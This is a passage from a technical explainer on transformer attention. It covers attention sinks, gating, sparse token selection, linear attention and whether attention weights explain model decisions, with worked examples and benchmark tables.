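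More layers and longer inputs create more paths, so if the argument is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. Both predictions held. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the marker was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on the same total amount of text but with different input lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token inputs and became much more common with longer inputs.

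Changing a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the opening marker had been removed. However, Gemma had learned to rely on that marker, so removing it disturbs the model in many ways. The test shows that the marker limits mixing between tokens in the trained model, but not that training produced the attention sink for this reason.

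The comparison of Llama models has a simpler possible explanation, which is that a larger model may have more specialised heads, most of which are not relevant to any one prompt. The experiment on input length is stronger because it changes little else, but longer texts also contain more irrelevant material for an inactive head to avoid. The two explanations are compatible, since a head can be inactive because nothing in the text is relevant to it, and its inactivity also keeps the tokens' vectors distinct. Neither set of experiments shows a model that cannot silence its heads failing from over-mixing as a result.

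### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo proved that a softmax head needs a sink for one simple task. Each input starts with a marker, followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger signal. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, except the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

The theorem concerns a single attention layer with one head. If its worst error on this task is small enough, then with high probability the head gives nearly all its weight to the marker at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

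1. Suppose the head gives a substantial weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output must be zero.
2. The value and output matrices must then map that token's content to almost nothing. Other tokens cannot reliably cancel it, because their content is random and the same token also appears in short inputs with few others.
3. The same matrices apply at the trigger, where the token's content must count towards the average.
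4. Take two inputs that differ only in this token's content. The correct averages differ, but the head's outputs are almost the same, so at least one of them is wrong.

The marker escapes this conflict because its value never has to count towards an average and can safely be zero.

Ran-Milo compared softmax with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the number of tokens instead of forcing the weights to sum to one, so all the weights can be zero at once. He proved that a single ReLU layer can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the marker. In experiments on 16-token sequences, trained softmax models formed strong sinks and ReLU models formed none, with comparable accuracy. The task and training were the same for both, so normalisation caused the sinks.

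The result also holds for other functions whose weights always sum to at least a fixed minimum, as long as adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. Sparsemax meets both conditions, so a sink is still necessary even though sparsemax can assign weights of exactly zero.

The theorem is weaker for networks with several layers, where it guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. It also leaves out feed-forward layers, which could remove an unwanted output. Even a single layer can avoid idle sinks if it has two heads. Both heads could average the earlier tokens and write results with opposite signs, which cancel until the trigger makes one head attend to the marker. Yet every head in Ran-Milo's trained two-layer, two-head model formed a sink, so training seems to favour the sink even where an alternative exists. In a model with four layers of four heads each,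 at least one head had no sink.

### A gate on each head's output

The gated attention of Qiu and colleagues gives a head a direct way to output nothing. It multiplies the result of ordinary softmax attention by a learned gate:

gated outputᵢ = sigmoid(xᵢW) ⊙ (weightᵢ₁ × value₁ + … + weightᵢₙ × valueₙ)

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters the attention layer at position i, and W is a learned matrix specific to the head. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns each component of xᵢW into a number between zero and one. The symbol ⊙ means that each component of the head's output is multiplied by its own gate value. The gate acts after the weighted average and before the output matrix. If the gate values are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the layer's output, whatever its attention weights are.

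Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants across a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. The table gives results for several versions of the larger model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
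|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate value for each component | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
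| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current query's token, and the gate can close. A gate on the value vectors does not meet the second condition because it depends on the token being read, so it cannot block that token for one query and let it through for another. Value gating cut the largest activation by almost 90% but left 29.7% of the attention weight on the first token, which is evidence against massive activations being the cause of sinks.

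Removing the sink probably explains only part of the improvement in quality. The gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost intact and still raised MMLU to 60.05. A gate also adds a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which otherwise have none between them. Qiu and colleagues tested the benefit of nonlinearity without a gate by rescaling each head's output to a standard size. Perplexity fell to 5.847, about two-thirds of the full gate's improvement, even though rescaling does not help a head output almost nothing.

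The gate made a larger difference when the researchers extended models beyond their training length. They trained models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, then used YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary position embeddings, to extend the limit to 128,000 without further training. The scores below are from RULER, a set of tests that includes finding and combining facts in long inputs.

| Model and input length | Without gate | With gate |
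|---|---|---|
| Before extension, 32,000 tokens | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| After extension, 4,000 tokens | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| After extension, 32,000 tokens | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| After extension, 128,000 tokens | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the sink did almost no measurable harm. Afterwards, the ungated model lost more than half its score at a length it had handled well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the position embeddings disrupted the attention scores that maintained its sinks, while the gated model did not depend on them. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the same gate.

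### A constant in the softmax denominator

Another remedy changes softmax itself by adding a positive constant c to the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / [c + exp(score₁) + … + exp(scoreₙ)]

Adding a positive constant c to the softmax denominator makes the attention weights sum to less than one. This has the same effect as adding an imaginary token with a score of ln c and a value of zero, so the model no longer needs to use a real token as a sink for attention when nothing is relevant. Evan Miller proposed setting c to 1 in 2023. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, instead learn a separate constant for each head.

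With c = 1 and the three tokens of the museum example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a total weight of 0.92, of which "nine" gets 0.61. If the scores are −4, −5 and −6, the total falls to 0.03 and the head outputs almost nothing. Ordinary softmax would give the same weights in both cases. Ran-Milo's theorem does not apply here, since the sum of the weights has no fixed minimum.

The constant does not solve dispersion. A thousand irrelevant tokens with scores of −4 would together still get 95% of the weight. To keep their total weight near zero, either the constant must grow with the length of the input or the irrelevant scores must fall. The constant also doesn't raise the weight of relevant tokens relative to other tokens, because it reduces all their weights by the same factor. This may be why it barely improved retrieval from thousands of documents in Gollapudi and colleagues' experiments.

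### Gating in very small models

Rizwan and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of gating in models of about one million parameters, using a set of measurements they call SinkProbe. The models had to find the value that belonged to a given key in a sequence of random symbols. Averaged over three training runs, the first token received 31.6% of the attention weight without a gate and 26.1% with one. But the ungated runs varied widely (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%), so the difference between the averages is too small to show that gating had an effect.

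The gate had also barely learned to close. Its average value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore does not contradict Qiu and colleagues, but it does show that adding a gate is not enough, because the gate must also learn during training when to close.

Rizwan and colleagues report that sink size, massive activations and position bias (how much a fact's location affects whether the model finds it) changed independently. The evidence is fairly clear for the first two, since the gate cut the largest activations from 74.9 to 36.2 with no reliable change in sink size. It is much weaker for position bias. On 768-symbol inputs, they describe the gated model as more biased, with its accuracy rising from about 22% for facts in the first tenth of the input to 50% in the last tenth. Yet in their averages by quarter of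 the input, the gated model's accuracy is almost the same in the first and last quarters (35.7% and 35.9%), while the ungated model's rises from 20.6% to 35.8%.

In a control experiment, Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every next symbol, and the weight on the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%. This fits the idea that sinks form when a model has to make predictions at many positions with nothing useful to read. However, neither version had learned the task well. They answered 33.3% and 32.0% correctly, compared with 25% for picking one of the four values in the sequence at random.

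Experiments on models this small can expose a flaw in a measurement or suggest a cause to test, but they provide very little evidence about how large a sink will be in a model thousands of times larger. The longest inputs had 768 symbols, so the question about million-token inputs in the paper's title remains open, as Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Wasted capacity or useful work

Each attention head has its own weight to distribute, so if one head gives 0.95 to the first token, another can still give 0.95 to the evidence. Rizwan and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they describe the 46.7% of weight on the first token as almost half the model's reading capacity. The percentage mostly reflects how many heads are idle at a given moment. Those heads still use memory and computation, but deleting one could do harm, because a head that is idle on a Wikipedia article may be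 active on code.

A sink can lower accuracy by taking weight from a token that a head should be reading, as in work by Yu and colleagues (2024) that Ran-Milo cites. But the nearly equal RULER scores before extension suggest that the loss is usually small at lengths the model was trained on. Some researchers also think that sinks carry useful information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. Under a causal mask, an opening marker cannot summarize the input that follows it, though a later sink could summarize the tokens before it.

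The clearest drawback of massive activations is lost numerical precision. To save memory, engineers often store activations with fewer bits, for example as one of 256 evenly spaced values. If the range has to run from −1,053 to 1,053, neighbouring values are about 8 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 rounds to zero. Removing massive activations avoids this loss, and gating does so by preventing them from forming. In models that still have sinks, methods that save memory by discarding or skipping tokens usually keep the first few, even though those tokens carry no information about the text.

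## Choosing a subset of inputs before attending

A gate can turn off a head's output when nothing is relevant, but the head must first compute a score for every token. The number of scores for a whole input grows with the square of its length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Several recent designs therefore exclude most tokens before attention runs, mainly to save computation. This might also improve focus, because excluded tokens get a weight of exactly zero, but relevant tokens also get zero weight if the selection misses them.

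### A small indexer and a shortlist

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, described DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which Zhipu AI's GLM-5 models also use. Each attention layer has a small additional component, the indexer, with its own queries and keys. For the current token t, it computes an index score for every earlier token s:

index score(t, s) = w₁·max(0, q₁·kₛ) + w₂·max(0, q₂·kₛ) + … + w_H·max(0, q_H·kₛ)

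Here H is the number of heads in the indexer. Token t provides a query q and a weight w for each head, and token s provides a single key kₛ that all the heads share. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores, and its ordinary attention heads run softmax over only those tokens. The indexer still processes the whole input, but it uses little compute because its vectors are short and it can use 8-bit arithmetic.

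Suppose the layer keeps two of the six tokens that come before the question in the museum prompt. The indexer has two heads. One responds to times of day, with query (1, 0) and weight 1. The other responds to signs that a statement is current, with query (0, 1) and weight 0.5. These numbers are again invented.

| Token | Indexer key | Index score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| museum | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
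| ten | (3, −2) | 3 + 0 = 3 | yes |
| now | (0, 2) | 0 + 1 = 1 | no |
| nine | (3, 1) | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | yes |
| roof | (−1, 0) | 0 | no |
| copper | (−2, 1) | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | no |

The layer then applies ordinary attention to "nine" and "ten". With their earlier scores of 2 and 1, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a thousand more words like "copper" would not change these weights. But "nine" still has 2.7 times the weight of "ten", as it did before the selection, because removing tokens does not change the ratio between the remaining weights. The evidence and its rival were both selected because they are times of day.

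If the indexer key for "nine" were (0, 1), its index score would be 0.5, and the layer would keep "ten" and "now" instead. It would then skip the ordinary attention score for "nine", even if that score would have been high. A later layer has its own indexer and might still select "nine".

### Training the indexer to imitate attention

DeepSeek-AI added the indexer to an existing dense model, meaning one whose heads attend to all earlier tokens, and trained it in two phases:

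1. In the warm-up, the model keeps its dense attention and only the indexer learns. For each query, the training target is the sum of all the heads' attention weights, rescaled to add up to one. The indexer learns to match this distribution over 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens.
2. In the sparse phase, each layer attends only to its 2,048 selected tokens, and the whole model trains for another 15,000 steps, or 943.7 billion tokens. The model learns from its errors in predicting text. The indexer still learns only to imitate the attention weights, now just among the selected tokens.

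All heads in a layer share one shortlist, so a token that matters to only one head could be left out, but this risk is limited. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 128 attention heads, so a token that gets weight a from one head has a share of at least a/128 in the indexer's target. At most 128/a tokens can have a share that large. If a is more than 1/16, that is fewer than the 2,048 tokens on the shortlist. An indexer that imitated dense attention perfectly could therefore drop a token only if no head gave it a weight above 1/16.

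Indexers imitate dense attention imperfectly, and the sparse phase of training does not directly correct them for leaving out a relevant token, because the target covers only selected tokens. Even an indexer that imitated dense attention perfectly would learn to keep any distractor that dense attention weights heavily.

### Quality compared with dense attention

DeepSeek-AI compared an experimental release of the sparse model with its dense predecessor and found no substantial drop in performance on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. However, the sparse model had trained on almost a trillion more tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

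*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports a more informative experiment on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. On the RULER test at 128,000 tokens, the dense model scored 79.21. Adding a trained indexer with everything else frozen lowered the score to 71.35. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the score was within 0.35 points of the dense model's at 128,000 tokens and 1.72 points above it at 64,000. The frozen version shows the effect of excluding inputs most directly, since the rest of the model was unchanged. Joint training let the model adapt to the indexer's selections, but it also gave the model more training overall.

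Any token can make DSA's shortlist, but a query cannot attend to the tokens left off it in that layer, and the drop of almost eight points shows that this can lower scores. The GLM-5 Team nevertheless calls DSA "lossless by construction", because no fixed rule puts distant tokens out of reach. The results for the full-size GLM-5 base model were mixed. At 128,000 tokens, switching from dense attention to DSA raised its score on questions from SQuAD from 79.7 to 86.0 but lowered it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, from 66.3 to 63.0.

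### Faster indexers and what they miss

The indexer scores every earlier token, so its computation still grows with the square of the input's length. *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) reports that with a million-token input, scoring and selection take 53% of the processing time before the first word of the answer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% in GLM-5.3. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 54.2% for the indexer alone at 128,000 tokens. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to avoid the full scan.

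Tests of faster selection methods usually measure recall, the share of the indexer's top choices that the faster method also finds. A full scan by the indexer has 100% recall by definition, even if it misses the evidence, so recall doesn't measure how well the indexer itself chooses.

One shortcut, HiSA, divides the text into consecutive blocks and represents each one by the average of its indexer keys. It scores these averages, picks the best blocks and runs the indexer only on the tokens inside them. Averaging can hide a strong match. With ordinary dot products, a block of 64 tokens in which one token scores 8 and the rest score 0 has an average of 0.125, so it ranks below a block whose tokens all score 1. A single relevant sentence surrounded by unrelated text can therefore rank below a passage that is vaguely on topic.

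Park and Hwu found that when HiSA passed a fixed number of candidates, about 8,000, to the indexer, its recall on GLM-5.3 fell from 83.9% at 16,000 tokens to 41.8% at 256,000. Their alternative, AttentionIndex, groups tokens with similar indexer keys wherever they occur in the text. With about 24,000 candidates from texts of a million tokens, it recovered 89.7% of the full scan's choices, compared with 67.2% for HiSA. The table gives GLM-5.3's accuracy with the same number of candidates.

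| Test | Full scan | HiSA | AttentionIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.8% | 62.6% | 77.5% |
| InfiniteBench | 83.0% | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| LongBench v2 | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.7% |

Only the selection differs between the columns, so these results are good evidence that missed tokens cause wrong answers. The loss is largest on RULER, where many answers depend on finding one particular item. Park and Hwu suggest that the model may fail some LongBench v2 questions even with the right tokens selected, because that benchmark emphasizes reasoning more.

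Other shortcuts reuse a shortlist across layers. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed three-quarters of the indexers from a 30-billion-parameter model with little loss of quality, cutting the time to process 200,000 tokens from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. Removing indexers at regular intervals lowered quality, so they searched for the layers where removal did the least harm. Early layers were among the most sensitive to removal.

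Sharing works because neighbouring layers select similar tokens, but reports differ on how similar. Bai and colleagues report that adjacent layers share 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, measured a Jaccard overlap (shared tokens divided by all tokens that either layer selects) of 0.42 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 in GLM-5. For lists of equal length, that means neighbouring layers share about 59% and 41% of their tokens. The models and texts differ, which may explain the gap. Where the overlap is low, a token that one layer omits has a good chance of being selected in the next, unless that layer reuses the same shortlist. GLM-5.2 runs a new indexer only in every fourth layer, so one omission can persist through four layers.

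DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead reduces the number of items to choose from. According to *AttentionIndex*, the model compresses every four tokens into one entry before indexing. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 of the model's layers select 512 entries each, while another 20 read text compressed 128 to 1. In those 20 layers, a sentence such as "It now opens at nine" may be only a small part of one entry.

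### Blocks of tokens and adaptive shortlists

Models can also be trained with block selection. MoBA (Lu et al., 2025) selects blocks by the average of their keys, much like HiSA, and then applies ordinary attention to the tokens inside them. In Native Sparse Attention (NSA; Yuan et al., 2025), a query attends to compressed summaries of the text, to the tokens in a few selected blocks and to a window of recent tokens. If the selection misses a block, the summaries may still preserve its general topic, but probably not an exact number. Reading whole blocks suits the hardware because a block's tokens are next to one another in memory, but it also brings in the irrelevant words around the relevant ones.

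A fixed number of blocks or tokens is too many for some queries and too few for others. *DashAttention* lets the number vary, in three steps:

1. A learned query summarises each block as a weighted average of its keys.
2. Each head compares its own query with these summaries and uses α-entmax to decide how much each block counts. Blocks with zero weight drop out.
3. Softmax runs over the tokens in the remaining blocks and favours tokens from blocks with larger weights.

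The final output varies smoothly with the block weights, so the model can learn the selection directly from its prediction errors. A top-k rule prevents this because it either includes an item or leaves it out.

*DashAttention* also criticises how other block methods combine heads. To save memory traffic, heads that share keys and values also share a list of blocks. NSA and InfLLMv2, a similar method, average the heads' softmax weights over blocks and then take the top k. As the number of blocks grows, the averaged weight spreads across them and the differences between blocks become very small, which could make the selection noisy. With α-entmax, each head can give most blocks a weight of zero, so the average is above zero only for blocks that at least one head selected.

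The proof assumes that the number of blocks each head keeps grows more slowly than the input, so it does not guarantee that a trained model will stay selective. Even when the weights are dispersed, small differences between them can still rank the blocks correctly. The experiments favour the complete design, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from this change. On HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model that skipped about 75% of the text scored 46.9% with DashAttention, 45.9% with InfLLMv2 and 35.8% with NSA, compared with 47.7% for full attention.

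This comparison may put NSA at a disadvantage, because all three methods started from a model pretrained with full attention, while NSA was designed to be used from the start of training.

### Tokens that mark others as outdated

An indexer scores each token by how well it matches the current query, regardless of what comes after that token. In Selective Attention (Leviathan et al., 2024), a token can reduce the scores that later tokens assign to an earlier one. These reductions accumulate, and the layer subtracts the total before softmax. In the museum prompt, the second sentence could lower the score of "ten" because it replaces that opening time with a newer one. "Ten" would then receive less weight from the question, even though it matches well.

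This is one of the few designs that could lower a competing token's score because the token is outdated. However, the causal mask prevents the second sentence from using the question when it lowers the score of "ten". If the question is about the old opening time, the evidence needed to answer it has already lost weight. A large enough reduction, or a memory-saving step that deletes masked tokens, would make that evidence unavailable.

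### Selection by forgetting

Linear attention layers replace the list of earlier tokens with a fixed-size matrix in each head, called its state, which every new token updates. In the simplest version, a token with key k and value v adds the matrix kvᵀ to the state S, and a query q reads out Sᵀq, which is the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q. Reading therefore takes the same amount of computation after a million tokens as after ten.

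Suppose the key for the museum's opening time is (1, 0). The head first stores "ten" under it, with value (0, 10), and then "nine", with value (10, 0). A query of (1, 0) returns (10, 10), a tie between the old time and the new one. The delta rule avoids this by writing only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key:

u = β(v − Sᵀk), and then S becomes S + kuᵀ

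The gate β, between zero and one, controls how much of the old value the new one replaces. With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one completely, so the query returns (10, 0) and the layer can no longer retrieve the old opening time.

Overwriting causes trouble when two different facts have similar keys. Suppose the state contains only the museum's opening time, "nine", under the key (1, 0), and the text then adds that a gallery opens at ten, with key (0.8, 0.6) and value (0, 10). For the gallery's key, the state returns 0.8 × (10, 0) = (8, 0), so with β = 1 the rule writes (0, 10) − (8, 0) = (−8, 10). A query for the museum now returns

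(10, 0) + 0.8 × (−8, 10) = (3.6, 8).

The layer favours "ten" for the museum, although no sentence in the text gives that time. Without the delta rule, the result would have been (10, 8), which still favours "nine". Keys with more components can be more distinct, but at most 128 keys with 128 components can all be exactly perpendicular to each other, far fewer than the facts in a long document.

Many of these layers also let old content fade. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole state by one forget factor at each step. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate factor for each key component, so some content can last much longer than the rest. Small differences in these factors matter over long texts because their effects compound. With a factor of 0.999 per token, 37% of a stored value remains after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after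 10,000.

Because a fixed state loses detail, models often combine linear layers with layers that keep every token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens of input. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 global layers, which use gated softmax attention. SemiAnalysis reports that the released configuration file places a global layer at every fourth position up to layer 92 and another at layer 93. The global layers can therefore still recover a detail that the KDA layers have overwritten, but only if a global head can single it out among up to a million tokens, and those heads are again subject to dispersion.

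The GLM-5 Team tested a simpler mix by converting half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter dense model and training it on another 190 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens, RULER accuracy fell from 75.3% to 64.0% with Gated DeltaNet layers and to 67.0% with a simplified version that reused more of the original weights. On RepoQA, which requires finding a piece of code from its description, scores fell from 65.8% to 56.2% and 58.5%, respectively. The simplified version scored higher than the original model on HELMET's tests of learning from examples in the prompt, 81.8% compared with 77.4%. This fits the idea that a fixed state preserves general patterns better than exact details. We cannot predict from this experiment how well Kimi K3 retrieves details, because K3 uses a different kind of linear layer and was not converted from this dense model.

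### Savings in cost and resistance to distraction

The savings in computation and memory are well established. Sparse attention attends to far fewer tokens per query, and linear layers don't need a store of keys and values that grows with the input. The GLM-5 Team reports that DSA reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long inputs. The evidence that these designs also make models harder to distract is much weaker.

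In theory, selecting a subset should bring some benefit. If a head attends to 2,048 tokens and the evidence is among them, a score lead of 9.8 over every other token is enough to give the evidence a weight of 0.9, whatever the input length. Dense attention over a million tokens would require a lead of 16. But an indexer mostly discards poor matches and tends to keep the tokens that compete most with the evidence. Similar records can even crowd the evidence out of the shortlist. A hundred records of 30 tokens each would fill all 2,048 places if every one of their tokens had a higher index score than the evidence.

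RULER's multi-key tasks, in which a model must find one item among others of the same form, come closest to a direct test. *DashAttention* reports results on these tasks at 16,000 tokens. On the hardest of them, every sparse method tested did worse than full attention at every model size.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 48% | 60% | 96% |
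| DashAttention | 26% | 40% | 86% |
| InfLLMv2 | 16% | 28% | 52% |
| NSA | 6% | 10% | 12% |

The same experiments suggest that selection may be more useful during training than afterwards. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DashAttention but allowed to attend to every token at test time averaged 86.7% on RULER, compared with 85.3% for a model that used full attention throughout. The two smaller models also improved on RULER. The gains are small, and an average over thirteen tasks cannot show that they come from better handling of distractors.

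All three sparse methods in the table choose blocks, so the results may not carry over to DSA, which chooses individual tokens. DeepSeek-AI and the GLM-5 Team compared DSA with dense attention and reported overall scores on long inputs, but neither kept the length fixed while adding rivals or making them more similar to the evidence. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the million-token results for Kimi K3 are benchmark scores without measurements of where attention goes. There are therefore almost no tests of whether learned selection makes a model less distractible than a dense model with the same training.

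## What attention weights reveal about a model's decisions

When sparse attention gives a token a weight of exactly zero, the head cannot use that token. A large weight is harder to interpret. Researchers often display attention as a heat map, with darker shading for words that have larger weights. The darkest words are reasons for the model's answer only if the answer depended on them.

### The dispute over heat maps

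In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and used one attention layer to average the resulting vectors. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first was how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. The second was the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the word. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With word removal it was about 0.3. In simpler networks that encoded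 each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the recurrent encoder, which mixes information about other words into each vector before the attention layer weights it.

Jain and Wallace then held the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. On one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was practically the same. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Hospital notes that indicated diabetes were an exception. In those notes, a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

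In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, and in a film review of 179 words, many different sets of weights can produce the same prediction, which is a single number. A second explanation also does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test gave every word the same attention weight. On two news datasets this barely lowered accuracy, so attention could hardly explain predictions there, and they dropped both datasets. They then trained entire networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This was possible, but the weights usually could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found.

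In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They supplied the weights to a simple network that processed each word without its neighbours. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. SST is a set of short film-review excerpts.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
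|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently pick out words that are informative on their own, but this does not show that the original network relied on those words. The adversarial network for IMDb scored 0.905 with its own encoder, while the simple network scored only 0.700 with the same weights. The adversarial network's encoder must have moved the useful information to other positions.

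*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises the adversarial training because a network that has to reproduce another's mistakes will tend to learn similar patterns and therefore similar weights. The result also depends on the task, as *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the same method to produce different weights for question answering or inference between sentences.

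The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer. They accept that their adversarial networks give reason for caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention weights. Neither paper tested transformers, where several layers and a residual stream make the weights even harder to interpret.

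### Why weight and influence come apart

Suppose one head reads four tokens of the museum prompt. The second column below gives invented attention weights. The third gives the vector that each token would add to the residual stream if its weight were 1, after multiplication by the value and output matrices. The vector's first component favours the answer "nine" and its second favours "ten".

| Token | Weight | Vector at full weight | Weighted vector | Length | Push towards "nine" over "ten" |
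|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.60 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.08 | 0 |
| "nine" | 0.20 | (10, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | +2 |
| "ten" | 0.10 | (0, 10) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| "opens" | 0.10 | (9, 9) | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.27 | 0 |

A heat map would highlight the full stop, which has three times the weight of "nine" but contributes the least to the output. "Opens" contributes a longer vector than "ten", but it raises the scores of both hours equally, so it does not help the model choose between them.

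In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Heads in BERT, a language model from Google, often give large weights to the separator token between passages, but by this measure those tokens contributed little, as attention sinks generally do. Across BERT's heads, the weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. BERT also reduced the contribution of very common words by giving them short vectors, while its attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

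In deeper layers, a token's position is also a poor guide to what its vector contains. The vector at a full stop may summarize the sentence before it, so a head that attends to the full stop may be getting information about "nine" indirectly. The residual stream also carries each position's vector forward without any attention, so a model could predict "York" after "New" from the vector at "New" and the feed-forward layers, whatever its heads attended to.

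A model's attention weights can be similar whether it follows an instruction or breaks it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

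### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to trace weights in deep layers back to the original tokens. It averages the heads in each layer and gives half of the total to the residual connection:

A = 0.5 × (average attention weights) + 0.5 × I

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own vector. Multiplying the matrices A of all the layers adds up every path from an input token to a given position, where each path's value is the product of the weights along it.

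Suppose that in layer 1 the full stop after "nine" gives 0.8 of its weight to "nine" and 0.2 to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the last token of the question gives 0.6 to the full stop, 0.1 to "nine" and 0.3 to itself. After halving, the path from the question through the full stop to "nine" contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the direct path adds 0.05. Rollout therefore assigns 0.17 to "nine" and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the full stop, compared with raw layer 2 weights of 0.1 and 0.6.

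A related method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from each input. Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout and flow with raw attention in a six-layer model that chose between singular and plural verbs. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by the effect on the prediction, and compared that ranking with each method's. In the final layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In a larger model that classified film reviews, the correlation with gradients was close to 0.1 for all three.

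Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, so it would still give the nearly empty full stop in the earlier table a high share. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same result whichever answer one wants to explain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore limits its claims about "influence" to the rollout calculation rather than the model's actual vectors.

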